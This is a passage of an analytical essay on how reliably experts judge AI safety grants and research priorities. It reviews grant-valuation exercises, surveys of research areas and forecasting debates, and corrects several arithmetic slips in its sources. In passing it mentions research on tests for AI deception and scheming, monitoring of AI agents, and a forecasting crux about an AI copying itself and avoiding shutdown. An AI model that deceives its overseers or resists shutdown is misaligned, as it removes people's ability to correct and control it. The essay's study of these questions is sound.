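This leaves 7.8 per cent for the other seven grants, on which Open Philanthropy spent about 86 per cent of the money. If researcher 4 was right, nearly all the benefit came from two grants that together cost less than $600,000. The Oxford grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships but cost 2.7 times as much, so it was only about 1.2 times as good per dollar. A funder deciding where to put the next dollar would have learned very little from the Oxford grant's 71 per cent share of the total value.

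According to Sempere, many of the researchers attributed most of the value to a single grant, and the group widely regarded several grants as close to worthless. They disagreed about how far a grant could have negative value. All nine grants had already passed Open Philanthropy's review, but the researchers clearly did not think they were of similar merit.

### After the discussion

Sempere describes the final estimates as "fairly concordant", because the researchers' 90 per cent intervals now mostly overlapped. His example is the Oxford grant, for which the six intervals were:

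0.1 to 1,000; 48 to 90; −16 to 54; 41 to 124; 23 to 233; 20 to 180

Five of these intervals include the whole range from 48 to 90, so most of the group partly agreed, in that they could accept that this one grant produced half or more of the total value. The sixth interval, −16 to 54, belongs to someone who thought the grant might have done harm. All six intervals overlap only between 48 and 54. A funder would want to know about the possible harm, which a count of overlapping intervals doesn't show.

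Overlap is also a weak test of agreement. If two researchers each give an interval that spans a factor of ten, the intervals overlap even when the middle of one is almost ten times the middle of the other. The interval from 0.1 to 1,000 spans a factor of 10,000, and because all nine grants share about 100 units, it will overlap with nearly any positive estimate. Even so, the researchers' pairs of intervals failed to overlap 19 times. But overlap cannot show that the researchers would have ranked the grants in a similar order, and Sempere reports no correlation or other measure that could.

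The 100-unit scale can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. If one researcher gives a grant 0.1 units and another gives it 3, their values differ by only 2.9 units, but the second researcher thinks the grant was worth 30 times as much.

The final table also contains errors. A commenter noticed that one researcher's interval for the fellowship was 250 to 320, although their median was 35. In the same row, the lower bound for the whole group was −73, although no individual researcher gave a value below −2.4.

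It is even harder to tell how much the discussion changed the estimates. About a month passed between the first estimates and the discussion, so some opinions may have changed in the meantime. The first estimates were also means and the final ones medians, which Sempere calls a methodological accident. That alone could make a large difference. A lognormal distribution with an interval of 0.1 to 1,000, for example, has a median of 10 and a mean of about 500. One participant also missed the discussion and only read the notes.

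Sempere suggests that if the researchers did move closer together, they may have acquired the same knowledge and rationally come to the same view, or they may have been swayed by social pressure and groupthink. He adds that deference can be good if the group correctly identifies whoever knows most about each grant. But if five people defer to a sixth, their six matching numbers contain only one person's information. One participant thought the convergence came mostly from common sense and from people moving points between grants, and little from the pairwise method.

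Sempere concludes that convergence is "a weak and positive signal of accuracy". He appeals to Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current opinions cannot keep disagreeing. If people do keep disagreeing, something has gone wrong, and it is good when they stop. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the opinion they settle on is correct, and groupthink produces agreement just as well as good reasoning does.

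As Sempere says, a better check would be to have a separate group value the same grants independently and compare the results. NeurIPS did this with its papers, but nobody did it here. Without that comparison, the first guesses are the better evidence on how reliably individuals judge such grants, because the researchers made them before they talked. Even those guesses were not fully independent, since everyone had read the same briefing.

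### From a grant to a percentage of existential risk

For important decisions Sempere recommends a different approach, which is to break a grant's effect into steps and put a probability on each. He tried this on GovAI, the Oxford group whose work on the global politics of AI had come out so well. GovAI's plan for having an impact includes getting people into positions where they can carry out safety strategies. Sempere's quick guesses were:

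- a 12 per cent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) before 2030
- a 30 per cent chance that, if so, it happens in Britain
- a 90 per cent chance that, if so, the company DeepMind builds it
- an increase in the chance that this goes well from 50 to 55 per cent, thanks to GovAI

The reduction in existential risk should then be

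0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.00162, or 0.16 per cent

Sempere gives 0.081 per cent, exactly half as much. He seems to have multiplied by the initial 50 per cent as well, which would be right if GovAI had raised the chance from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with intervals. The chance of AGI before 2030 became 1 to 30 per cent, for example, and GovAI's effect became 0.1 to 10 percentage points. He reports that this version gives 0.52 per cent, about six times his first figure, and remarks that a difference of around an order of magnitude shouldn't be very surprising. But the four distributions, using the intervals he prints, have means of about 0.090, 0.251, 0.890 and 0.026, and the product of these is 0.052 per cent, so he most likely misplaced a decimal point. A few lines later he gives the figure as 0.72 per cent.

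| Version of the calculation | Reduction in existential risk |
|---|---|
| Single numbers, as Sempere gives it | 0.081% |
| Single numbers, with the full five-point increase | 0.16% |
| Intervals, mean as Sempere gives it | 0.52% |
| Intervals, mean recalculated | 0.052% |
| Intervals, median recalculated | 0.011% |

These figures differ by a factor of almost 50, and all come from one person's guesses about one grantee. The recalculated distribution is even wider, with a 90 per cent interval from roughly 0.0006 to 0.2 per cent. The second significant digit of 0.081 is therefore not meaningful, and the first is unreliable too.

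One advantage of the method is that readers can find slips like these. Sempere prefers explicit calculations because others can scrutinise and challenge each step. If researcher 4 made a comparable mistake in reaching 71 per cent, readers have no way to find it.

Lifland found the result too optimistic. He also objected that the calculation leaves out field-building (drawing people into AI governance and training them), which he considered GovAI's main route to impact. Sempere based his most important input, the five-point increase, mostly on the fact that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had gone on to lead long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He calls the estimate very crude and could imagine a better one anywhere from below 0.5 to above 5 points. None of his versions allows for GovAI having made things worse.

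This imprecision hardly matters for deciding whether the grant was worth making at all. Sempere cites an estimate by Linch Zhang that funders should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 per cent. At the lower price, a reduction of 0.052 per cent, the recalculated mean, is worth $520 million, about 1,200 times what the Oxford grant cost. The estimate could be too high by a factor of a thousand and the grant would still be worth slightly more than it cost, as long as its effect was positive. But many other grants would pass such an easy test too, and a funder with a limited budget has to choose between them.

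Relative values can help with that choice, because the chance of AGI before 2030 affects the value of most AI safety grants in a similar way. A mistake about it largely cancels out when a researcher compares one grant with another. Sempere, crediting Gooen, makes a similar point about changes in how large or valuable people think the future will be. A mistake about the increase from 50 to 55 per cent does not cancel out, because that increase is specific to GovAI. If the true increase was 0.5 percentage points rather than 5, researcher 4's favourite grant might fall well behind the scholarships.

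## Fifty-three specialists rate 105 research areas

Sempere's six raters all judged the same nine grants, which makes their answers easy to compare, but six people whom Sempere knew are a narrow sample. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues surveyed a wider group for *Expert Survey* (2025). They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 responded. Most of those invited had written papers that the team had used as examples of the areas.

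Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise, read a short description of each area, and could skip any area they did not know well. They made 546 assessments in all, an average of about ten per person but only about five per area.

### What the raters had to judge

Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

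- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The importance question comes much closer to measuring relevance to existential risk than anything on a conference review form, but its threshold is far below existential scale. One airliner crash can kill more than 100 people. A respondent who thought research in an area would prevent accidents of that size but do nothing to prevent extinction could honestly give it a 5.

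The scale also records agreement, not the size of the benefit. Two specialists might both strongly agree that an area would reduce the risk significantly, even if one expects a cut of a fifth and the other a cut of nine tenths. The scale would not show differences of several orders of magnitude, like those in Sempere's exercises, because the responses would all fall within the top one or two options.

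Respondents could not separately indicate that research might do harm, because "strongly disagree" covered both useless and dangerous work. One respondent worried that progress in the top-ranked area, forecasting the new abilities that appear as models grow, could also speed up dual-use AI capabilities, offsetting the safety benefit.

### How firm is the ranking?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the top six, with the number of raters in brackets:

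| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
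| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all 5s. If one rater had given it a 3, its mean importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42, which would have ranked it sixth. The only other area with a perfect importance score, on how language models reason, is in the same category and also had three raters, presumably the same three.

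Multiplying makes the scores less certain, because an error in either mean carries over into the product. If the two errors are independent, the relative errors combine roughly like this, where SE is the standard error:

(SE of promise / promise)² = (SE of importance / importance)² + (SE of tractability / tractability)²

Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, which lies between the extremes that O'Brien and colleagues publish. For an area with means of 4.5 and 4.25, the standard errors are then:

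| Raters | Each mean | Promise score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The difference between two areas with four raters each has a standard error of about 4.4, which is more than the 4.25 points separating the first and sixteenth areas in the ranking. The errors may well be larger, since the same people gave both ratings, and someone who is too keen on an area will probably overrate it on both.

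The results are more reliable for the areas with the most raters. The 16 raters of hidden-capability detection agreed unusually well, and the actual spread of their ratings gives a standard error of about 0.8.

Even the choice of areas in the published top fifteen is doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the fifteen averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability, and two areas that meet both thresholds are missing.

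The formula also reflects a particular funder's budget. Access control, which restricts who and what can reach an AI model's internal parameters, had a mean importance of 4.75, the same as tests for deception. But its tractability was only 2.75, and it ranked 44th. A government with a billion dollars and ten years to spend would have little reason to follow that ranking.

### Where the raters agreed and where they split

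O'Brien and colleagues list the five areas with the lowest variance in ratings and the ten with the highest. Since every rating is a whole number, the mean and variance of a small group usually allow only one or two sets of individual answers. For four of the areas, the importance ratings must have been as follows:

| Area | Variance | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
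|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and metrics (14 raters) | 0.44 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods (8) | 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures (12) | 2.63 | 8 or 7 | 0 or 2 | 0 | 3 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (7) | 2.95 | 3 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 | 2 or 0 | 1 or 2 |

(Where a cell has two figures, the first ones in the row belong together, and so do the second ones.)

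The two areas with high variance had no neutral raters. Verifiable architectures are AI systems built so that engineers can prove things about their behaviour. Seven or eight of the twelve raters strongly agreed that this area mattered and three or four disagreed, so its mean importance rating of 3.92 does not reflect a shared lukewarm approval. The raters disagreed even more about its tractability, where the variance was 2.97.

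Evaluation methods had a higher mean (4.14) than verifiable architectures, although only four of fourteen raters strongly agreed. If the enthusiasts for verifiable architectures are right, that area is the more valuable of the two, but the averages hide this, as they do with divisive grant proposals.

The five areas with the lowest variance are all among the fifteen most promising. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a finding about evaluation research, but it is partly arithmetic. An area can only have a mean near 5 if most raters give it 4s and 5s, which leaves little room for variance. Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the agreement, because an area with a mean of 4.14 could still have a variance of about 2.7, and the observed value was 0.44.

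### The same field described in two ways

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, included one of the areas with the most agreement and one of those with the least. Respondents chose whole categories to rate, and both areas were in the same category, so the seven people who rated the second area were probably among the eight who rated the first. The difference in agreement is therefore unlikely to be due to different raters.

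The descriptions are a more likely explanation. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" meant developing rigorous standards for the methods' reliability and checking whether they still hold up when researchers use them to change a model's behaviour. "Feature and circuit analysis" meant finding scalable ways to identify the concepts a network represents and the pathways that connect them, and to use these to steer the network. A number of researchers have come to suspect that circuit analysis doesn't work, and they may want to validate it even more than those who believe in it do.

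So the two camps can give the same answer to the first question for opposite reasons. A funder who read the low variance as a consensus in favour of interpretability would be wrong, because the raters agreed about testing the methods but not about what the tests would find. More generally, raters will tend to agree about an area whose description names a goal and disagree about one whose description names a technique.

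This evidence is only suggestive. The larger variance is 5.3 times the smaller, and with so few raters a ratio that extreme would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The two areas also come from lists of extremes, which weakens the evidence further, and they differ in substance as well as wording. A proper test would give randomly chosen raters different descriptions of the same research, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do.

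A set of forum polls shows that wording can change the same person's answer. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked readers how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when they are being tested. One reader, Vasco Grilo, reported answers that could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer considerably after a comment clarified the question. These readers are a few forum volunteers, but they describe a kind of occasion noise that a survey with one fixed wording cannot detect.

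Broad wording may also explain some of the agreement reported in large joint documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports "a high level of expert agreement" on priorities. Its summary lists priorities such as harder tests of cyber capabilities and better monitoring of AI agents, but doesn't rate them. Few people who work on AI safety would object to either, but they could still disagree about which should get the next million dollars.

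### Specialists judging their own fields

Respondents chose what to rate, so each area was rated by people with some attachment to it. For example, all six areas in the category on interactions between several AI agents finished in the top 18, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of growing concern about such systems. But at most seven people rated any of the six areas, and they had picked the category themselves. Researchers who study interacting agents presumably do so because they think the subject is important.

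Not everyone promoted their own field. The three people who rated the theory of how deep learning works gave its four areas mean importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67. Their scores could reflect modesty, harsher use of the scale or the true value of the work. The survey was anonymous and did not ask respondents which areas they worked in, so nobody can check how much they favoured their own research.

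Nobody can properly compute an overall intraclass correlation either, because the respondents did not all rate the same areas. Theorists rated theory and security specialists rated security, so if one group rates more harshly, that difference in harshness (level noise) looks like a real difference between research areas.

Comparisons within a category are more reliable than comparisons across categories, because mostly the same people rated all the areas in a category. For example, about ten people rated five ways to supervise AI systems that are hard for humans to check. Their mean importance rating was 4.10 for debate, in which AI models argue against each other before a human judge, and 3.10 for training a model on another AI's feedback.

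A further 29 areas received two or fewer ratings on one of the questions, and O'Brien and colleagues left them out of the ranking. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. Two of the omissions are awkward for anyone interested in existential risk. One is the design of tests for whether AI can carry out AI research. The other is research on preventing AI from concentrating power in a few hands. When Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, the centralisation of power was among the five they thought most severe. (They rated risks and not research, so a high score does not mean that anyone knows what to study.)

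### "Directional" results

O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat their results as "directional", and as one piece of evidence among many. They give several reasons:

- They had hoped for more than 53 respondents, and coverage of the areas was uneven.
- Machine learning academics may have pulled the scores towards topics that are popular in their field.
- The $10 million budget and two-year horizon work against slow or expensive research.
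- Respondents suggested 16 further research directions, so the list of 105 was incomplete.
- The field had already moved on by the time of publication, with the arrival of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

Calling the ratings "directional" seems right for the broadest contrasts. Detecting hidden capabilities scored 18.6 with 16 raters, while causal incentives, a formal approach to giving AI systems the right incentives, scored 8.4 with 10. That gap is about five standard errors, so random error among the raters can't explain it, though harsher scoring by a group of theorists could explain part of it. The order of individual areas near the top is too uncertain to call even "directional".

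Their advice to funders is less cautious than these caveats. They recommend funding independent tests of dangerous capabilities, citing "strong expert consensus" as one reason. The tests for weapons and cyber capabilities rank high, but only three or four specialists rated each, and neither is among the five areas whose ratings varied least. They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which they call a strong signal. That result is unsurprising, because the specialists each rated about ten areas in their own fields.

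### A common list in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, although O'Brien and colleagues hoped to develop a continuously updated version. The closest thing to a repeat covers only AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop run by the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular. Before discussing the projects, fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society scored the same 68 projects from 1 to 5 for their importance to AI security. That includes ordinary cybercrime and the theft of AI models, so these scores do not measure existential risk either.

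The standard deviation of the scores for a project ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89. Giving experts the same list removes much of the self-selection problem, though they could still skip projects. One could estimate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) from the individual scores, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Gekker and colleagues converted the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, because they thought the descriptions in their scoring guide implied much larger steps than a five-point scale allows. The conversion rewards strong support and changes which projects rank highest. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first with an average of 46.89. The only set of scores that produces this average is four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, from nine experts. Confidential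 computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, came fourth with 42.73, and its scores must have been four 5s and seven 4s. On the original scale, confidential computing would have ranked above the national strategy, with an average of 4.36 compared with 4.00.

The conversion also magnifies noise. The top-ranked area's average has a standard error of about 16 points, while only 11.7 points separate first place from tenth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. Their main tables show disagreement as shades of pink instead of numbers, because standard deviations on the converted scale look alarming even when experts differ by a single point on the original scale.

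The same conversion would reverse the earlier comparison in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Verifiable architectures would average 58 or 66, depending on which of the two possible sets of ratings is correct, and evaluation methods would average 34. These numbers are illustrative, since "strongly agree" does not mean "ten times as important as agree". But the order of the two areas depends on how much more a 5 counts than a 4, and the survey gave respondents no way to specify that.

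Both panels rated confidential computing, which allows a rough comparison between them. Its mean importance was 4.57 among O'Brien and colleagues' seven raters and 4.36 among the eleven at the workshop. Both groups also thought it hard to do. Its tractability was 3.43 in the survey, and in the 2026 study it had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out, much as O'Brien and colleagues had found for security research.

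## Do experts disagree because they picture the risk differently?

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask their specialists how they thought a catastrophe would happen. So when the specialists disagreed about an area such as circuit analysis, nobody can tell whether they held different theories of the danger or just read the description differently. The disagreement counts as pattern noise either way, but a reviewer's beliefs would predict the verdict only in the first case. A few surveys and one long debate give some evidence on this, because the people who ran them asked about beliefs as well as worries or priorities.

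### Fifty-nine people before a summit

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, filled in a questionnaire. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers share their answers. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was 25 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 14 and 50 per cent.

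Some of this spread arises because respondents define the outcomes differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said need not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more or much more. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14.

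That second average is close to neutral because it combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions. The organisers had asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer.

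A plausible explanation is that people who expect AGI within a few years doubt that anyone will have learned to control it by then, while people who expect it later think companies will have time to solve that problem and worry more about who will own AGI. The organisers did not report reasons, so this is a guess. The dates respondents gave were only weakly related to their overall risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so dates account for about 6 per cent of the variance.

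### The next dollar and the total value

Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States came out on top. Only 15 per cent, or about nine people, picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. (Someone who picked three fields at random would include it 21 per cent of the time.)

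These leaders were asked what additional money would achieve, so their answers don't mean they have lost faith in technical research. Suppose technical research has so far lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, but another $10 million would lower it by only 0.01 points because the best projects already have funding. Suppose also that advocacy has lowered the risk by only 0.1 points, but another $10 million would lower it by 0.05. Advocacy would then be five times as good a use of the next $10 million, even though technical research has achieved 50 times as much so far. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved far more support and that the answers mostly reflected which seemed most neglected.

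Sempere's six researchers had the opposite task of judging everything that finished grants had achieved. A person could put a technical grant at the top of Sempere's list and leave technical research off the summit's list without contradicting themselves.

One reader pointed out another ambiguity in the −2 to +2 scale. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one danger meant less for another. Others may have assumed the whole field would grow and voted for more of nearly everything. Two people with identical views could therefore rate misaligned takeover differently, one giving it −1 and the other +1.

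### Did the summit create the agreement?

The same reader's more serious objection was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the group's best-known members, and then polled them and reported that leaders in AI safety agreed. Several of the memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The reader guessed that people of this kind account for about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed groups with other views, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

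An organiser agreed that the summit selected for a certain outlook, but thought the memos had mattered less than the critic supposed. The organisers highlighted some memos at first, but soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from AI that does what its owners want got many votes, and some of the highlighted memos got fewer. Many attendees had probably also completed the survey before reading much.

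The reply is a better answer to concerns about the reading list than to concerns about the guest list, because the organisers had invited the people who voted for the memos. The choice of guests could easily explain the strong support for work on human takeover, and a gathering of MIRI sympathisers might have produced a different average. Shared memos are less likely to explain the split over misaligned takeover, or risk estimates that ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. If anything, a more varied guest list would have widened these differences.

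### From a picture of the danger to a research priority

Interviews give a better idea of how such beliefs might affect someone's view of research. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Some thought more about slow, structural harms such as extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Four stressed carelessness at companies building the leading proprietary models, while one worried more about people misusing models that anyone can download.

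These differences would affect how a reviewer rates a proposal for, say, a monitoring system that a company runs on its own servers. The four who fear careless companies might rate it highly. The expert who fears downloadable models would value it much less, because whoever downloads a model can run it without the monitor. David Krueger, another of the experts, sees humanity's failure to coordinate as the underlying problem and compares it with climate change. A reviewer who shares that view may expect little from any safety method that competing companies have no incentive to adopt.

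The write-up does not match each participant's picture of the danger with the research they favoured, so the link between the two is an inference. As a group, participants most favoured interpretability, testing models from the outside and governance research. People with different fears may sometimes back the same work. The interviewer also warns that participants understood the questions differently, and that nobody from MIRI was available for interview, although many participants criticised MIRI.

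### Tools and agents

Severin Field looked for similar patterns among machine learning researchers more generally. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports answers from 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. These are the averages for four of them:

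| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated, people can switch off a misbehaving AI, and developers should build AGI sooner. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect AI to develop drives of its own and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

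The answers are correlated in roughly this way, but they do not show two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, and such correlations would also appear if researchers were spread evenly between the two extremes. Many seem to be in the middle. Of the sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

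The averages for safety researchers appear to come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. They still differ from the academics on whether the risks are overstated, by about three and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But the gap on self-preservation drives, which are central to the picture of AI as an agent, is smaller than one standard error.

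Field also suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) fairly well, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But respondents who knew the literature may have read it because they were already worried.

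In an experiment, Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect. But a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this stage.

The correlations in both surveys are small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which again leaves about 95 per cent of the variance unexplained. Part of the reason may be that single survey questions are unreliable, because noise in the answers shrinks a correlation:

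observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answer 1 × reliability of answer 2)

If both answers have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.25. The link between world view and worry could therefore be considerably stronger than it looks. Alternatively, the rest of the disagreement could come from careless answers and other beliefs that nobody asked about.

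### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long and serious discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

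Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups learned to describe the other side's arguments well. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 barely converged:

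| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups narrowed from 25 to about 20 percentage points, but the concerned group's median forecast was still 167 times the sceptics'. The discussion achieved less than this narrowing suggests, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

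The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

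This sounds like a poor result for two months' work, but there is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are rare. Take an event that both sides consider 20 per cent likely. If it happens, a concerned forecaster goes from 25 to 6.2 per cent and a sceptic from 1 to 3.4. If it does not, they go to 29.7 and 0.4. (Rosenberg and colleagues use nearly the same figures to illustrate how informative a question can be to each side.) The event would bring the two within 3 points of each other, yet the gap they should expect is

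0.2 × (6.2 − 3.4) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 0.4) = 24.0

which is exactly the gap they have now. As long as neither overtakes the other, a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides also disagree about the likely answer. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about the near future of AI and disagreed about extinction, which leaves few questions of that kind.

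The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90 per cent for the median sceptic, 88 per cent for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were much closer for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

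Rosenberg and colleagues found more general habits of thought behind these forecasts. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The cruxes suggest how the two groups would rate research, although nobody in this project rated any. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were about alignment and progress in alignment research. An experiment that catches a model resisting shutdown might change a sceptic's mind but mostly confirm what a concerned reviewer already expected. A theoretical result about alignment might change the concerned reviewer's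 mind but have little effect on the sceptic's.

Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that people take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence, though they may simply defer to that person. Either way, peers would tend to change their minds together.

Track records do not yet show which group to trust. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong …?* (2025) compares forecasts on 38 questions from the earlier tournament with outcomes by then. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical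 Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. These results favour the experts on near-term AI, but they are limited evidence about whose forecasts of extinction are more accurate.

### What most AI researchers worry about

The people in these debates are a small part of the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey of 4,260 authors of AI papers, who answered in June and July 2024. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 replies into categories, and some replies went into more than one:

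| Main worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues take the last figure, 3.4 per cent, as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. That is a fair point about priorities, but the figure depends on how they drew the categories. They counted alignment, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified "safety" separately, and adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 per cent. Some of the people worried about malicious use may also have had weapons of mass destruction in mind.

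A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how large they think other risks are. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of respondents in a large earlier survey of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. The two results are compatible because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about losing their job, which seems nearer and more certain.

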